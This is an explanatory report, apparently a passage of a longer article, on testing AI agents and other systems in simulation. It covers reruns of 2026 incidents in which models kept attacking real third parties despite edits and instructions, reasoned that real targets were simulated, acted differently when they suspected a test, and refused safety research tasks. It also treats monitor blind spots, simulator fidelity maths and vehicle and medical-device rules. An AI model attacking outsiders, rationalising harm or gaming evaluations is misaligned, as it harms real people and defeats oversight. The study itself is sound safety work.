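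After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the attack rate did not change, and the model continued in every run even with all 16 edits. Although the true share of runs in which it would stop could be as high as 11%, given 25 runs, the edits had little effect on whether it continued.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%), so the instruction did not reliably prevent the attack. The edited summary was also inconsistent, because its list of next steps still included the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would normally appear in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

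"Attack" has a broad meaning in these results. It includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

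The experiment doesn't quite show that the model knew it was doing harm and carried on. The answers and the attacks came from different runs, and a question about harm may prompt the model to consider something it would otherwise have ignored. In runs where the models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. For many runs, the evidence fits equally well with the model never having considered the harm.

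When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a project file that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model complete tasks, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

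### What an edit reveals about the original run

These experiments measure the effect of an intervention, namely how often the model would attack after the edit, given everything earlier in the transcript. They don't establish what would have happened in the incident itself if that fact had been different.

In its incident, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking. This was probably luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each further stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of the runs would have stopped after about 120 actions. But if the same reasoning kept leading the model to continue, many runs might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

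For a single run, resampled rates give only bounds, calculated with the same formulas as for the patient who worsened. Suppose the original run attacked. If the attack rate is 45% both with and without the edit, the chance that this run would still have attacked after the edit could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The edit could have prevented every original attack while turning an equal number of harmless runs into attacks. That seems unlikely when the edited fact is a sign that the target is real, but the rates alone can't rule it out. If the edit reduces the rate from 45% to 10%, the upper bound is 22%, so the edit would have prevented at least 78% of the original attacks. If the rate falls to zero, it would have prevented all of them.

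### Keeping the random draws fixed

To get a single answer instead of bounds, a tester has to hold the randomness of the original run fixed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, and a random draw picks one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), treat this draw as a Gumbel-max model, like the one used earlier for simulated patients. The tester saves the random noise while the model writes, edits the earlier text, and generates the continuation again with the same noise and the new probabilities that result from the edit.

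Most recordings don't include the noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues inferred it from the text, much as Oberst and Sontag did from patient records, and reused it with the changed model or prompt. They used this method to study techniques for editing a model's knowledge or behaviour, and found that changes meant to be narrow also altered unrelated text.

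Suppose the decision depended on one token, "upload" or "stop". The model chose "upload", which had a probability of 45%, and adding a warning would have reduced that to 20%. Ordinary resampling with the warning gives "upload" in 20% of runs. Replaying with noise inferred from the record gives it in 20/45, or 44%, because a run that chose "upload" the first time probably had noise that favoured it. A developer needs the 20% figure to judge how well the warning would work in future, while an investigator needs the 44% figure to judge whether it would have prevented this incident.

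In practice, a decision to attack extends over hundreds of tokens. Once the new text departs from the old, the noise saved for the fiftieth token is applied to a different sentence, which weakens the connection to the original run. The method also requires the model's full token probabilities, which outside investigators rarely have, and it doesn't account for randomness in the tool results. As with patients, no data can confirm that Gumbel noise is the right choice. Anthropic and AISI both resampled with new random draws, so their results measure how often a behavior occurs across runs.

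### Momentum, artificial edits and graders

A rerun keeps everything the agent did before the cut. By the time Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, its notes already described a plan, an account and a history of earlier attempts. Some of the attacks in the reruns may just continue this pattern. Anthropic suspects this momentum effect in all three incidents it studied in depth. As evidence, it cites the scope reminder, which lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own work. However, a model might also give any instruction less weight as it gets further back in the context. Putting three turns of unrelated text after the reminder would help separate the two explanations.

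AISI found a similar drift. Even with all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 said increasingly often as the attack went on that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence mostly suggested otherwise. A grader examined the tool results from those 25 runs and found that they were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

Momentum makes comparing models especially hard, because every model except the one that produced the transcript has to continue another model's work. At the key moment in the PyPI transcript, Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every rerun, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of them. But Opus 5 almost never declined at a similar moment in the research model's transcript, so either transcript alone would have been misleading about Opus 5.

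The edits can also distort the result. Ordinary network software doesn't state that a server is real and not a replica, so the line that reduced Mythos 5's uploads to zero may have worked as a hint from the testers. Even neutral text can have an effect. When Anthropic inserted a neutral thought into the research model's reasoning, 14% of runs stopped, compared with 5.5% when it inserted nothing. All runs stopped when the inserted thought was that the environment was real, and none stopped when it was that the environment was simulated. The 14% is the fair baseline for these two results because it includes the effect of inserting any thought.

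Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the word "personas", which the original summary used for real people, with "people" even in their baseline runs, which had no other edits. The baseline summary was therefore slightly more accurate than the one Mythos 5 read during the incident.

Graders make mistakes too. If the true attack rate is p, and a grader catches a share s of real attacks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, the measured rate is

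f + (s − f)p

When s and f are the same with and without the edit, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true one, so grading errors make a real effect look smaller but can't produce one where none exists. For example, if s = 90% and f = 5%, a true fall of 40 percentage points would show up as a fall of 34.

An edit can distort the results if it also influences the grader. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the PyPI transcript, and the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when the researchers hid the model's reasoning, which had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. An edit that makes the agent write about real systems could therefore change the verdict on identical actions. A grader that looks only for a specific act, such as an upload, is less vulnerable. AISI used Opus 5 to grade every model, including Opus 5 itself.

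### Fresh scenarios and newer models

Both organisations also built new simulated exercises so that their tests did not depend on a single transcript. Anthropic created a capture-the-flag task that the agent could solve only by going outside its stated scope. AISI generated 100 scenarios in which the agent had a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it, then measured how far each of eight models went towards attacking a third party. The table combines the results.

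| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |

The two columns are not comparable. Anthropic counted any of several acts, including faking an identity, and the model that ran its exercises tried to provoke them. AISI's column counts only the last of five stages. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

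Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but Opus 5.5's reasoning for holding back mainly cited scope or harm, while GPT-5.5's mainly cited practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mainly cited practical obstacles when they held back, so all three models might attack more often if attacking were easier.

The later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests. But the earlier Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs in Anthropic's test, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a step in a steady improvement.

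### Better training or recognition of the test

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement since Mythos 5, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test.

Anthropic tested the effect of training directly by taking a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and training it further with more tasks that reward appropriate behaviour, such as giving up when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. Graders scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 2.8 after the additional tasks, and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The released model and the one given extra tasks both started from the midpoint copy, so the difference between them probably came from the later training. However, the scores only measure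 reasoning in simulations, and the extra tasks might also have taught the model to recognise such tests.

The evidence for recognition comes from AISI's 100 scenarios. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it appeared much more often in the reasoning of more recent Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

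A model may attack more if it thinks its surroundings are fake, since nobody would be hurt, but less if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do harm when they did reach it. These results are encouraging, but they would also occur if the two models suspected that someone was testing their conduct.

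GPT-6 Astra's results are the hardest to interpret because in 89% of AISI's runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. AISI therefore left it out of the main analysis of the edited summaries. Its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on a real network, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

### What the earlier tests missed

Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, while noting that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In the later replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The earlier tests had not included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and simulated and had no solution within its scope.

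The same tests had also influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company had trained one version with an early set of the tasks that reward appropriate behaviour and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

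Anthropic's standard testing before release now includes exercises with no permitted solution, tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking out of its restricted environment, and a simplified copy of another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic is also adding runs with thousands of turns and tests with several agents, but it expects that its tests still have other gaps. AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access, is introducing live monitoring of its tests, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

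## Checking the simulator against reality, and the rules that require it

A simulated test is more informative about the real system when the simulator matches that system more closely. Claims about rare failures require a much closer match than claims about common ones.

### Why rare failures demand so much fidelity

Let P_sim(A) be the probability of an event A in the simulator and P_real(A) its probability in reality, with the same policy in control. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two over all possible events:

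d = max over A of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)|

A failure is one of these events, so

P_real(failure) ≤ P_sim(failure) + d

Suppose a policy fails once in a million simulated runs and d = 0.01. The guarantee for the real system is then 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. If the simulated failure rate fell to one in a billion, the guarantee would still be about 1%.

The same simulator could be good enough for a weaker claim. Curcio and colleagues required a policy to break its limits in at most 1% of simulated scenarios. With d = 0.01, that would guarantee that the policy breaks them in at most 2% of real scenarios. They also tested their policies on a real cart and a real quadrotor, with and without severe disturbances.

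The bound describes the worst case, in which every run that the simulator misrepresents ends in a crash. Suppose one real drive in 100 crosses wet leaves, which the simulator leaves out. If the car handles leaves well, the omission does no harm, but the tester can't learn that from the simulator. Showing that d is below one in a million isn't practical either, because it would take millions of real runs, about as many as measuring the failure rate directly.

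A tighter bound applies when no trajectory is more than R times as likely in reality as in the simulator. The real failure rate is then at most R times the simulated rate. With R = 10, a simulated rate of one in a million means a real rate of at most ten in a million. But this requires a simulator that can produce everything that can occur on the road, including leaves.

Ordinary errors can matter too. Suppose the simulated car at the pedestrian crossing brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the real one brakes at only 5.5. The real car needs 13.1 metres to stop instead of 12, so the longest safe detection delay falls from 0.67 seconds to 0.58. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.05 seconds, the real collision rate is 10 per million crossings, while the simulator gives 1.6, so an 8% error in braking makes the estimate about six times too low.

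### Small errors at every step

A simulator computes a run in short steps, and each result is the starting point for the next. Suppose that at every step, its distribution over next states is within ε of the real one in total variation. Imagine the simulated and real runs side by side, with their random events matched so that they agree whenever possible. They separate with probability at most ε at each step, so after T steps

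d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε

At ten steps per second, a 100-second drive has 1,000 steps. If ε is 0.0001, the limit on d is 9.5%. To get d down to one in a million, ε would have to be about one in a billion.

In practice, errors may grow more slowly than this. When a car drifts slightly in its lane, steering back removes some of the error. Simulators that generate images have less to correct their errors. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a robot's policy chooses an action based on a generated image, and the simulator generates the next image from that action. If a cup vanishes from one image, it may be missing for the rest of the run, so short runs are easier to simulate accurately.

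### Matched runs and rankings

Testers can't measure d, so they compare particular outcomes. In the cleanest comparison, called a matched pair, they set up the same scene in reality and in the simulator and run the same policy in both. Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms, which can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

Researchers often report how well simulated scores track real ones across several policies. *RoboWorld* compared the simulated scores of eight policies with their results on a leaderboard based on real robots. The correlation between scores was 0.989, and the rank correlation, which considers only the order, was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking of eight gives a rank correlation of 0.976, so the simulated order was almost perfect. The comparison took 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor.

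Rank correlation treats all swaps alike, but confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm. The mean maximum rank violation accounts for the size of the real difference between swapped policies. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest real difference in performance, and then averages these differences over all policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, swapping the last two gives (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.3 percentage points, while swapping the first two gives (20 + 20 + 0)/3 = 13.3.

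*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used both kinds of measure and found that further training improved a learned simulator. But it compared only three policies, with five real runs per policy on each task. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

A simulator can also rank policies correctly while being heavily biased. If three policies fail 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, and the simulator gives 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, the correlation is 1, but every estimate is a tenth of the true rate. Learned simulators do tend to underestimate failure rates. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* made the tasks easier than in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found slightly higher scores in simulation and recommends using its simulator to pick promising candidates. Its test scenes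 came from the distribution used to train the simulator, so the bias could be larger in unfamiliar scenes.

A simulator used for release decisions also needs to be calibrated. Among scenarios where it predicts a 10% chance of failure, about 10% should fail in reality. *WorldComposer* (2026) comes closer to showing this, because its simulated and real success rates were roughly equal as well as correlated (0.91). However, the simulator has to be calibrated for the specific outcome the release decision depends on. A simulator that accurately predicts how often a robot arm picks up a cup could still be wrong about how often the arm hits someone's hand.

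*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a simulator must look realistic, respond correctly to the policy's actions, and agree with real outcomes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that it should reproduce how policies fail when conditions change. This check is useful for safety testing because two simulators can give the same average score even if the policy's failures come from poor lighting in one and an unfamiliar object in the other.

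### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Matched pairs can also correct the simulator's results, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The tester draws scenarios at random from those the agent will face, runs n of them both in reality and in the simulator, and runs another N in the simulator only. If Y is a real outcome and f a simulated one, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

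The first average comes from the extra simulations. The second, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error on the paired runs. The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes the estimate less precise.

Suppose a robot fails in 6% of 10,000 simulated runs. In another 200 scenarios that the tester runs both ways, it fails 10 times in the simulator and 16 times in reality. The rectifier is (16 − 10)/200, or 3 percentage points, so the estimated real failure rate is 9%. The real runs alone would give 8%, but the robot's simulated failure rate on those 200 scenarios was 5%, which suggests they were slightly easier than average. If the robot failed both ways in nine of the scenarios, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the real runs alone. Getting the same precision without the simulator would take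 about 370 real runs.

With plenty of simulated runs, the method helps only if the rectifier varies less than the real outcomes do:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f) < Var(Y)

If real and simulated outcomes vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this with a real robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The arm had to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, and earned partial credit for completing part of the task. They used 60 paired trials and hundreds of additional simulated trials. One of their policies, π₀, is a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects.

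| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a single task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows show how much the correlation depends on the choice of scenarios. The simulator correctly predicted that one starting position was harder than the others. After the researchers removed that position, the simulator could not predict which of the remaining trials would go badly.

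To get the higher correlations, the researchers used the same random seeds in both versions and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly shifted starting positions, because a single simulated run predicts a single real one poorly. Their confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials if the paired and extra scenarios come from the same distribution. The experiment didn't fully meet that condition, since the extra simulated objects came from a separate library. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to delicate manipulation tasks, using Gaussian splatting to rebuild the real scenes.

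A related method, control variates, multiplies the simulated results by a coefficient fitted to the pairs, so that a poor simulator counts for less. *Sim2Val* (2025) used it on recorded drives to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections. With 138 paired scenes, the confidence interval was as narrow as with 807 real scenes. This depended on a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real results. A correlation that high is to be expected when the simulator rebuilds each recorded drive with the same policy in control. A candidate policy that left the recorded path would probably be harder to predict. Badithela and colleagues also warn that this method's intervals can be too narrow when there are few pairs, and in their test the problem grew as they added simulations.

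Neither method can confirm a failure rate of one in a million from a few hundred real runs. Even if the simulator and reality agree in all n pairs, the simulator could still miss failures in up to 3/n of real runs by the rule of three, which is 1.5% for 200 pairs. Testers can measure near misses instead, but they need a separate argument about how often near misses become crashes. Dejavu, the release test that uses production records, does not depend on the simulator's fidelity, but it limits only the average cost.

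### When the agent can recognise the test

A simulation has to be realistic in everything the agent can perceive, including details that have nothing to do with its task. A driving policy that receives only positions and speeds can't react to shadows, so its simulator doesn't need realistic ones. But a language model agent reads file names, dates, error messages and email addresses, and any of these could suggest that the situation is a test.

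If a judge sees equal numbers of real and simulated transcripts, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. So if a judge is right 95% of the time, d is at least 0.9. Accuracy near 50%, as in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, sets no upper limit on d.

A detectable difference changes the result only if the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share s of simulated runs and never in real use. The measured rate of harmful behaviour is

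s × h_test + (1 − s) × h_real

where h_test is the rate when it suspects a test and h_real is the rate otherwise. Let s be 90% and h_real be 10%. If the agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, the measured rate is 1%, ten times too low. If it decides that nothing it does can hurt anyone and causes harm in 60% of those runs, the measured rate is 55%. The investigations of the 2026 cyberattacks raised both possibilities.

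### A simulated coding deployment

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* summarises an attempt to make such tests harder to recognise. The institute published the full account in April 2026. The tested model works as a coding agent inside an AI company, while another model plays the user and makes up the tool results. Some of the tasks would change how future models behave, for example by making them less autonomous, and the researchers looked for signs that the agent sabotaged the work.

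Human reviewers confirmed no sabotage and rejected the few cases that an automated grader had flagged. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often openly refused safety research tasks. Refusing is better than secretly doing bad work, but it leaves fewer runs in which sabotage could have occurred.

A model could recognize a test by its environment or by its task. To isolate the environment, the researchers took summaries of real coding tasks from AISI staff and ran them in the simulation. When asked, models could not reliably tell these runs from the real ones. They could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes.

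More realistic tools may not solve that problem. Suppose a model handles a million real tasks for every 1,000 tests, and a certain kind of high-stakes request appears in 10 of the real tasks and 500 of the tests. A model that knew these numbers could conclude that such a request had a 98% chance of being a test, even if every detail was perfectly realistic.

The study also measured two kinds of recognition. Recognition is unprompted when the agent mentions a possible test while it is working, and prompted when it can identify a test if asked. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned tests much less often than Sonnet 4.5, but it was at least as good at identifying them when asked. A low unprompted rate therefore doesn't show that a model can't recognize tests. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but that result is even harder to interpret because the researchers could not read its reasoning.

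### European rules for automated cars

Regulators of cars already require manufacturers to justify their simulators. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It is in force, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Part 4 of its third annex sets out a credibility assessment covering five properties of a simulator:

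- capability: what it can do, and the risks of using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the driving system and the conditions where the system will operate

The manufacturer has to document all this in a "simulation handbook". It must list the simulator's assumptions and limits, show that the simulator's code works and that numerical errors such as rounding stay small, and identify the inputs that affect the results most. In the crossing example, this last check would show how much the collision rate depends on the strength of the brakes.

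The manufacturer must then compare simulated results with real ones, using measures such as time to collision or the moment braking begins. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed. Random simulations must be repeatable, and the manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval. The approval authority reviews the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

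The regulation gives no figure for how closely simulation must match reality. The manufacturer sets the threshold and must justify that the tolerance "is acceptable for the test objective". The scenarios chosen for validation must also be enough to show that the simulator works equally well in other scenarios, which no finite set of comparisons can fully prove.

After approval, the manufacturer must report critical incidents without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the system's performance is consistent with the assessment made before release. Regulators can use these reports to discover that a simulator was too optimistic, although this could take years for very rare failures.

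The rules matter more as the EU permits more automated vehicles. The original scheme limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit with cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour. It adds physical test scenarios for parking, for which the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but leaves the credibility assessment unchanged.

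### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and that any virtual test environment they use needs validation. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and real-road tests, so simulation alone would not be enough.

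According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the nearly complete drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how critically each authority reads the manufacturer's argument. Adoption by the forum is only a step towards national law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its own standards in the coming years.

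### Guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives nonbinding recommendations on simulated evidence for medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). This guidance relies on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, under which a model needs stronger evidence the more it influences a decision and the more harm a wrong decision would do. The European car rules use much the same two factors to decide which simulation tools need a full assessment.

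The FDA guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance does not apply to standalone machine learning models. A developer could therefore use it to justify a physiological simulator that tests a trained dosing policy, but apparently not a simulator that is only a neural network trained on patient records.

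### How virtual patients replaced animals

The FDA accepted a physiological simulator for this purpose long before it wrote the guidance. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much causes dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia). An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that decides the dose. Developers used to test new controllers on animals before trying them on people.

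Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator to replace those tests. Its equations track glucose and insulin through the stomach, liver, blood and other tissues after a meal. It also reproduces the errors of particular sensors and the way particular pumps deliver insulin (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). Its 300 virtual patients are split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Any controller that turns glucose readings into insulin doses can run in it, including one trained by reinforcement learning.

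The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials on 18 January 2008, according to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers. On 17 April the agency approved a human trial of a controller based entirely on simulated tests. The University of Virginia said this had cut development time from several years to six months. A later review, *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, reports that nobody has since used animal experiments to design such controllers.

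The FDA accepted the simulator despite large gaps in the data behind it. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that reliable data on how people vary existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers assumed that people with diabetes vary to the same degree and adjusted the averages, then adjusted them again for children.

Trials in people then exposed a more serious error. The simulator underestimated the risk of hypoglycaemia, the outcome an insulin controller most needs to avoid. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that patients using automated insulin delivery had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual patients did.

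Part of the cause was that insulin has a stronger effect when blood sugar is already low, which the original equations left out. The 2013 version multiplies the effect of insulin by

1 + r × risk

where r is a constant for each patient and the risk term grows as glucose falls below its normal level, until it reaches 60 milligrams per decilitre. The developers checked this change against 32 patients whose glucose doctors had deliberately lowered to 50. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, and removed virtual patients with implausible physiology.

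The early error did not make the FDA's decision unreasonable, because the simulator had replaced only animal testing, and the human trials that followed revealed the problem. The review *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients. Simulation mainly helps developers test extreme situations and reject poor controllers early, and each simulated day takes less than two seconds to compute.

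### What the rules leave to the developer

The rules for cars and the guidance for medical devices set out what developers should justify, but mostly don't specify how good the result must be. A car manufacturer chooses the validation scenarios, the measures, the tolerance and the safety margins, and an authority decides whether the reasons are convincing. The European credibility assessment doesn't require an upper limit on d, or a calculation of how simulator error would change the estimated rate of fatal crashes. A manufacturer could show that simulated and real braking distances agree within 5% and still estimate a rate of rare collisions that is several times too low.

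None of these rules applies to a language model agent that works on computer systems, and there seems to be no comparable law for its developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice under the Act adds that test results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Neither is as specific as the simulation handbook, which covers stored versions, validation data and justified tolerances.

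Some organizations check their AI simulations voluntarily. OpenAI has published its simulation's error for a model already in service, and AISI measured how well models could tell its simulation from real use. In Europe, a car manufacturer would have to submit a comparable check to the approval authority before relying on a simulator for approval, but an AI developer can choose whether to do one.
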